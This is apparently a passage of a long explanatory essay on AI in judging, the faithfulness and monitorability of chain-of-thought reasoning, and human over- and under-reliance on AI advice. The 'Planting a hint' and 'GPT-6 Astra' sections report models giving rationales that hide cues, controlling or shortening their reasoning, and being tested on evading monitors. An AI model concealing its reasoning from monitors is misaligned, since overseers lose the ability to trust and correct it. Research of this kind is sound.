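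Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found the reverse pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the work, Posner and Saran describe trying to make the model decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

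Posner and Saran ask whether the model judged better or worse than the humans, and suspect the answer depends less on AI than on very old disputes about law. Formalists hold that a judge should apply only the legal rules. Realists reply that judges have always considered fairness and consequences too, and that the law would be worse if they didn't. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner, in an April 2026 lecture, made the realist case by asking whether you would want law students to be judges.

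Most people wouldn't, but experienced judges can be better than students overall and still have a bad habit that students haven't picked up. Sympathy looks like one in this appeal, since two defendants who make the same legal argument should not get different results because one of them is easier to like. A judge who thinks a rule would produce an injustice can say so in the written opinion, where other judges can review the argument, but the judges in this experiment wrote nothing about the defendant's characteristics.

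GPT-4o may have given the precedent too much weight, since Spamann and Klöhn describe it as weak. If so, the human judges were right to give it less weight but wrong to be swayed by sympathy, which GPT-4o rightly ignored. The experiment can't settle this, because it can show which facts influenced a judge but not how much each should have counted.

### A car accident

In *Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up, Posner and Saran examined which state's law applies when people from one state have a car accident in another. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had already put this question to 61 federal judges. Wyoming's fixed rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived.

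Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every case, while the judges did so in 52%. The other models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1.

A model can score 50% by applying one rule consistently rather than by guessing. If half the cases are in Wyoming and half are in South Dakota, a model that always applies the law of the place of the accident will get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong.

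The judges' 52% is harder to interpret. Posner and Saran point out that a standard gives judges some discretion, so what looks like an error may be a deliberate attempt to avoid an unfair result. But if the judges had been bending the law to help the party they felt sorry for, sympathy should have affected their decisions. This time it had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. In his lecture, Posner said the judges also made some factual and legal mistakes.

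The experiment has a design problem too, which *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes. The rule and the standard also pointed to different states' laws, so a judge who simply preferred to apply the law of the place of the accident would appear to obey rules and disobey standards.

GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that it can apply a stated legal doctrine without error, but weaker evidence of judgement, especially in South Dakota, where a "correct" answer means agreeing with two scholars' reading of a vague phrase.

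### When consistency comes from the instructions

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examined whether models can balance legal rules against justice. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just, whereas people weighed the two against each other.

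The models' decisions also varied far less than the humans' did. Consistency is usually good, since a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is free. But the models were consistent only for a given instruction, so whoever wrote the instruction would decide how much fairness counts. If one court tells its model to "follow the law" and another tells its model to "do justice", the two courts may treat identical defendants very differently, even though each court's system would look consistent when tested alone.

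Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid. Posner and Saran had little or no success with similar requests. The two teams used different cases and mostly different models, so the rigidity Posner and Saran found is probably not a fixed property of every language model.

Even a consistent system that responds to the right facts may weigh them wrongly. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and had a higher threshold for finding a defendant guilty, but they showed the same psychological biases, which repeated runs alone would not reveal.

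### Planting a hint

The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote about precedent, which had no detectable influence on their decisions, and didn't mention the defendant's characteristics, which apparently did influence them. Anyone who relied on their opinions would have misunderstood what decided the case. Spamann and Klöhn discovered this by changing the facts, and researchers can test an AI's stated reasons the same way.

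Faithfulness is the degree to which an AI's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Most leading models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, but this may not be an accurate record of how they reached it. In his lecture, Posner doubted that the legal reasons an AI gives are what motivate its decisions. He also pointed out that models learn from judicial opinions, which contain the "official story" of a decision rather than everything that influenced it.

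Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by adding a hint to the questions. Say a model answers 100 medical questions and picks a particular wrong option for 10 of them. The tester asks the questions again, adding that a professor favours the wrong option, and the model now picks it for 50. The hint has changed about 40 answers. If the model's reasoning mentions the professor in 10 of those 50 answers, it has disclosed the hint's influence in at most a quarter of the cases where the hint made a difference. The tester should also repeat the questions without the hint, because some answers would have changed anyway.

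Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), or included a user's suggested answer in the prompt. These cues lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible explanations for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

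Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek's R1. The training had not made the models' reasoning a full account of what influenced them.

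### GPT-6 Astra

The most detailed recent evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI measures monitorability, which is how well a second AI model, the monitor, can work out facts about the first model's behaviour from what the first model writes. This is a less strict standard than faithfulness, because the monitor may detect an influence that the first model never states.

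In some tests, OpenAI plants a hint and asks the monitor whether the hint affected the model's answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps a model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. If it catches 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0.

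Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length.

The gap remained in a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", where the planted cue changed Astra's answers but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the cue. A patient's doctor reading that rationale would see a medical argument and couldn't tell that something else had changed the answer. However, Astra's final answers to these questions cited the cue more often than its predecessor's did, so a doctor might learn more from the final answer than from the chain of thought.

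Astra is also better at controlling what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, and then Astra gave the correct answer.

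The worst results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what the model can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also found that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than its predecessor did. But in one test, merely telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning. The overall finding is more credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate this kind of flaw in its own product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

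### What imperfect reasons are good for

Written reasons can still reveal a good deal, even if they are incomplete half the time. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the model's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers.

How much a surgeon can learn from a model's stated reasons depends on whether they mention an influence. Suppose 400 patients' files each contain an irrelevant remark, and the remark sways the model's advice in 120 cases. If the model's reasons mention the remark in a quarter of those cases and in no others, the surgeon can identify 30 swayed cases with certainty. The remark also swayed the advice in 90 of the other 370 cases, or 24%. Before reading any reasons, the surgeon should have put the chance at 30%, so the lack of a mention is barely reassuring. If the reasons mentioned the remark in 90% of the cases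 where it mattered, the lack of a mention would lower the chance to about 4%.

A model's stated reasons are also useful as arguments, whether or not they caused its answer. If a model recommends an operation because the patient has a healthy heart, but her records describe heart failure, the surgeon can reject the argument without knowing what happened inside the model. Mathematicians can likewise check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. But unlike a valid proof, the reasons for a medical judgement usually don't rule out the opposite conclusion. The same true statements about a patient could support either surgery or waiting, so the surgeon would still like to know why the model chose one over the other.

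Written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. If a model can't do a twenty-step calculation without writing, it has to use the steps it writes to reach the answer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal such steps inside unrelated text. When the company told Astra to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem, it did, but its calculation was still readable. Astra apparently didn't need written steps to remember the name of the man on the white horse, so it could write about a desk and a mug instead.

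This protection covers fewer tasks as models improve. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without any written reasoning than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has suggested that the length of task a model can complete without it may have grown about tenfold.

Models may not need written reasoning to reach many judgements, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to how they decided. A model can recommend "operate" in a single word, so it may not need the two pages that come before it. Katz and Zamir found that asking models for reasons had little effect on the models' legal decisions, though it did affect people's. Writing the reasons may have played no part in the models' decisions, or it may have influenced how they decided but led to the same decisions. We can't tell which from this result.

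A surgeon can learn more by testing an AI model's stated reasons than by rereading them. If the stated reason for recommending surgery is that the patient's kidneys are failing, she can run the case again with healthy kidneys. If the recommendation changes, the kidneys probably mattered. If it doesn't, they may have had no effect, or the other reasons may have been enough without them. To help tell which, she can remove several reasons at once. She can also repeat each version a few times to allow for random variation.

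The surgeon can do this only for facts that she thinks to change. Researchers know what the hint is in an experiment because they planted it. But in a real patient's file, it could be a stray phrase in a referral letter that she would not identify and the model's two pages of reasons would not mention.

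## How well do people predict what a model can do?

A surgeon can test an AI system on a few cases, but she has to decide whether to consult it about hundreds of others. If it gave good advice about a blocked bowel, she may guess that it will give good advice about a burst appendix too. The benefit to her patients depends partly on how accurate these guesses are.

### From one answer to the next

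In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this kind of guessing the human generalisation function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), how likely a person thinks model *f* is to answer question *x* correctly, once that person has seen its answer to a different question, *x′*.

A more capable model can do worse in practice if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Its user works this out, gives it only arithmetic questions, and gets 100% correct answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do single-variable calculus too, because students learn that before multivariable calculus, and gives it equal numbers of questions on all three topics. Only 67% of its answers are correct.

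The second model may still be more useful if wrong answers do little harm. With 100 questions on each topic, its user gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, both users benefit equally. If it does ten times as much harm, the second user would have been much better off with the weaker model.

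Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise from a model's answers. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates, covering 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logical reasoning.

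For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs that seemed likely to change it. They then trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict people's reactions. It predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer.

The researchers used these predicted beliefs to compare eight language models. Let *b* be the belief that a model will answer a question correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For each question the score is

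*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

which rewards trust in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight α is higher when mistakes cost more. A user with a given α should rely on the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so an α of 1 means relying on it above 50% confidence and an α of 99 means waiting for 99%. Vafa and colleagues averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for three of the eight models, from the smallest to the most capable:

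| Model | User requires 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can do worse where mistakes are serious, because people see a few good answers and trust the model too widely.

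The evidence for this reversal is weak. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the average doubt about questions the model got wrong. People's predicted belief in those wrong answers was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4. The scores come from 500 random pairs of questions, so such a small gap may be partly due to chance.

The score also doesn't reflect how many answers a model gets wrong. Suppose GPT-4 gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, Alpaca gets 60 wrong, and users rely on about 60% of the wrong answers from each. GPT-4's users would then rely on 18 wrong answers and Alpaca's on 36. The study does suggest that people anticipated GPT-4's mistakes no better than those of a much weaker model. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

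### Judging a machine like a person

The assumption about calculus would be reasonable for a human student. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people make similar assumptions about AI. If a system fails at something people find easy, or succeeds at something they find difficult, they treat this as strong evidence about its general ability. In laboratory experiments, this distorted people's beliefs and could lead them to make poor decisions about when to use AI. For example, a surgeon who sees a system miscount the pills in a photograph may stop asking it about drug interactions, even though it may be excellent at answering those questions.

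*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Participants also tended to overestimate the AI's performance compared with their own.

People also tend to expect a model to choose as people would when there is no right answer. In an experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people made a series of decisions and predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose in the same situations. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to people's choices than to the model's. A patient might assume that an AI adviser weighs a long life against a comfortable one much as she would, and so not think to ask how it weighs them.

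Using a model doesn't necessarily correct people's mistaken beliefs about what it can do. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched and interviewed 20 students while they used Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Some wrote long prompts because they thought more detail would produce a more detailed answer, while others wrote short ones because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, the students often blamed their own wording. They may sometimes have been right, but people who always blame their wording will not learn what the system can't do.

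Popular descriptions of language models can lead people to underestimate or overestimate them. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that "just autocomplete" describes how developers first train a model but leaves out the product they build around it, which may search databases or run calculations. Someone who accepts the slogan will expect too little, while someone who thinks of the model as a humanlike mind may expect abilities it doesn't have. The same model can also be good at a task in one product and bad at it in another, so a surgeon may learn little about the version in her hospital from using a chatbot at home.

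### The confidence gap

People can also judge each of a model's answers by how it reads. A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are right, but people usually see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of that information reaches the reader in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).

Researchers took multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered, and trivia questions that a version of GPT-4o had answered. For each answer, they calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible replies. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

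People generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' multiple-choice answers. The study's design may explain some of this. The researchers chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so a person with a fair idea of the models' usual accuracy could have looked overconfident.

People were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions doesn't explain this as easily. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia, while readers scored 0.59 to 0.60.

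In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to mean much. A surgeon who reads two pages of advice may therefore feel better informed than after one sentence, but be no better at spotting a mistake.

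Readers responded to words of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. In those cases, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know enough about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A surgeon is better able to act on doubt, since she can order another scan or call a colleague.

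### Developers who thought they were faster

The people in these experiments were mostly judging unfamiliar questions, so experts might do better with work they know well. A trial with experienced programmers, run by the AI testing organisation METR, gives some reason to doubt that.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

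A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, although the developers thought it took about 80. Outside experts were further off, as economists had predicted a 39% time saving and machine-learning experts 38%.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points away from what the developers believed. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down programmers in general. These developers knew their projects extremely well and worked to high standards on large codebases, which left less room for AI to help.

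The developers could easily have missed the slowdown because they did each task only once. Each did about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, some with AI and some without, and a 19% difference would be hard to notice among so few. Surgeons have the same problem when they try to judge from memory whether an AI adviser has improved their decisions.

AI tools have improved since then, and METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Another 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), so AI may still have slowed down either group.

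METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, probably the ones on which they expected AI to help most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. It thinks developers probably work faster with AI now than they did in early 2025, but it can't say by how much.

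Surveys are easier to run than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026 about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates were that their work had become 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value can differ because people can save a lot of time on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

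METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of the added value than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or they may have given one result too much weight. METR also looked into the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

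### Experts who expected too little

People can also underestimate AI, especially when they predict what future models will do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results published after the survey closed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

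The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later survey about the longest software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The limit was 1.5 hours at the time. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but gave it only an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. These answers imply slightly more than one doubling within the year, followed by another that takes three or four years. There may be good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but if it doesn't happen, the experts who expected it will have underestimated progress again.

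Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a contest with 413 forecasters, in which three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st. They did well partly because they correctly predicted fast progress on a test of cybersecurity skills, while the average forecaster expected less. But one of them overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, and the other two overestimated progress on a test of AI research.

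People can expect too little from AI on benchmarks and too much from it at work, since a model may solve hard programming problems and still slow down someone who knows a project well. A surgeon who tried a chatbot two years ago and found it useless may underestimate what current systems know about rare diseases. If she then reads that one has passed a difficult medical exam, she may overestimate how much it will help with her own patients.

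### Asking the model

If people are bad at predicting what a model can do, perhaps they can use the model's own predictions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such predictions on programming tasks, where they could check the results.

In one experiment, language models estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 short tasks and then attempted them. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception and seemed to be improving.

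In the second experiment, overconfidence could reduce a model's earnings. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that declined only the tasks it couldn't do would earn 50 cents per offer. Each model had access to the results of its earlier attempts.

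Some models, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more contracts and made more money, mainly by turning down tasks they were less sure about. They didn't become much better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept roughly breaking even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities of success they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

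This kind of error matters for any system that decides when to call a person. For example, a system might be required to refer any prescription with more than a 2% chance of error. If it estimates the chance at 1% when it is really 10%, it will go ahead without referring the prescription to anyone.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave the models 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than those that didn't. The newest models in these experiments came out in late 2025, and Barkan and colleagues warn that future ones could improve quickly.

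The models' predictions may still be more useful than people's. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, but they cite work by Trent Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models typically predicted their own accuracy about as well as people predicted theirs, or better. Developers can also correct consistent overconfidence, as a hospital can adjust readmission forecasts that are consistently too extreme.

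Lowering a model's confidence estimates doesn't make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model that is well calibrated but wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model must also discard more than half of its right answers, which leaves it answering fewer than 40 out of 100 questions. The questions it declined would probably include many of the difficult cases on which a surgeon most wanted a second opinion.

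## Do people notice when AI advice is unsound?

A surgeon who can't predict where an AI system will fail might still recognise a bad recommendation. Hospitals count on this when they let an AI advise and leave the decision to a person. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting correct AI advice and rejecting wrong advice, and "overreliance" for accepting wrong advice. Measuring either requires knowing the right answer, so most experiments use questions with known answers.

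### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose an AI gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor accepts 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. She rejects the rest, works those cases out herself, and gets 60% of them right.

The doctor accepts right advice in 72 cases. She rejects 8 pieces of right advice and 4 of wrong advice, and she is right in 60% of those 12 cases, or 7.2. Together the doctor and the AI are right in 79.2 cases, slightly fewer than the 80 the AI would get right alone.

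Setting advice aside helps only if she is more accurate than the AI on the cases she picks. In the 12 cases where she set it aside, the AI was right in 8, or 67%, and she was right in only 60%. If she did the opposite of what the AI advised in those cases, as she could in a yes-or-no decision, she would be wrong in the 8 and right in the other 4, for a total of 76 correct decisions.

Being more sceptical in general makes things worse, as the second row of this table shows:

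| Right advice she accepts | Wrong advice she accepts | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 79.2 |
| 70% | 60% | 75.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 |
| 90% | 50% | 82.8 |

The most important improvement would be for her to accept less than 80% of the AI's incorrect advice while still accepting 90% of its correct advice. She could also improve the result by deciding cases better on her own. If she were right in more than 67% of the 12 cases where she rejects the AI's advice, the pair would beat the AI alone, even if she were no better at spotting bad advice.

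The invented acceptance rates are close to some real ones. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment in which 359 people answered questions and could choose to ask a chatbot. They followed 92.7% of its correct advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice.

In other experiments, people were far less willing to take advice, but hardly better at choosing which advice to take. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong.

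Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues use, separates a person's general willingness to accept advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. The measure of that ability is

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Somebody who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores 0, and somebody who accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice scores about 2.6. The chatbot users' rates give a *d′* of about 0.6 and the rates from the ten datasets about 0.4. The comparison is rough, because the second figure covers only cases where people began by disagreeing. But one group trusted AI too much and the other too little, and neither could tell good advice from bad at all well.

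### When people and AI work together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI generally did better than people alone. But on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came mainly in tasks where people made a decision, while people who used AI to create something did relatively better.

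Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The doctor's arithmetic gives the same result. A surgeon advised by an AI can therefore be more accurate than the surgeon alone but less accurate than the AI alone. The experiments predate current models, but better models make it more likely that people will reduce the AI's accuracy, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to override.

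Whether people correct unsound advice also depends on its source and the direction of the error. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The researchers showed each teacher a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade and told them, at random, that either a fellow teacher or an AI had given it. Both groups corrected overly generous grades about equally often. But teachers who thought the grade came from an AI were significantly less likely to correct it when it was too harsh, which increased the researchers' measure of unfairness in grading by 22%.

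The two groups saw the same grades, so the label alone must have caused the difference. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, so a school that picks its most technically confident staff to supervise an AI grader might be picking the wrong people.

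### Advice that was wrong by design

Following an adviser who is usually right makes sense in most cases, so an experiment with a good AI can't easily show that people trust it too much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by using questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Few people describe such details online, so language models tend to make them up. Participants could always decline to answer.

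In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could choose to consult the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with the option to consult it. When the AI's advice appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

Across the experiments that didn't pay people for accuracy, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that access to AI must have led some people to abandon correct answers they would otherwise have given. Participants' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

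The participants had no particular reason to expect an AI to be bad at film trivia, and leading models could answer most of these questions. People who accepted the advice may have been following a rule that is usually sound but failed here. Because almost all the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show how well people would have distinguished it from good advice. They do show that people who are given an answer rarely stop to ask whether anybody knows it. A surgeon who would otherwise have called a specialist might not do so if an AI had already given her a plausible recommendation.

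### Doctors and students

In the newest of the medical trials, misleading AI explanations significantly lowered junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having none (Solan 2026, *Study*). If both kinds were equally common, these students would have been better off without the AI. A real system would presumably mislead them much less often, but its correct explanations would still do little to offset the harm.

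Qualified doctors make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. Part of that gap is the benefit of good advice, since neither group worked without AI.

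Experience gives people some protection against unsound AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

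Computer-aided detection can also make skilled readers worse without doing the same to less skilled ones. An essay in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but a system that marks suspicious areas could plausibly draw an excellent reader's attention away from an unmarked one.

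Doctors in these experiments couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and the researchers planted far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In practice, doctors might catch a larger share of errors because they know more about the patient, or a smaller share because they see little reason to check a system that has been right 200 times.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

When the evidence supports more than one answer, accepting the AI's answer can't be shown to be a mistake. But the person may still be deferring, which means letting the AI's preference settle a choice they were supposed to make. Deferral can happen whether or not a right answer exists. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that measured deferral, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the technical results.

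The participants were 50 professional analysts experienced in causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%.

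Each analyst had to make four decisions about method before making a recommendation. The researchers had chosen two defensible options for each decision, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent made the strongest honest case it could for its option. The Romanian news agency Mediafax adds in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that the agents had instructions not to distort the data and to change their position if the evidence contradicted it.

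The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, in *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, gives the figure for each decision:

| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce, or equally | 90% |
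| How to compare farms | By adjusted levels of productivity, or by changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or those enrolled in the service | 81% |

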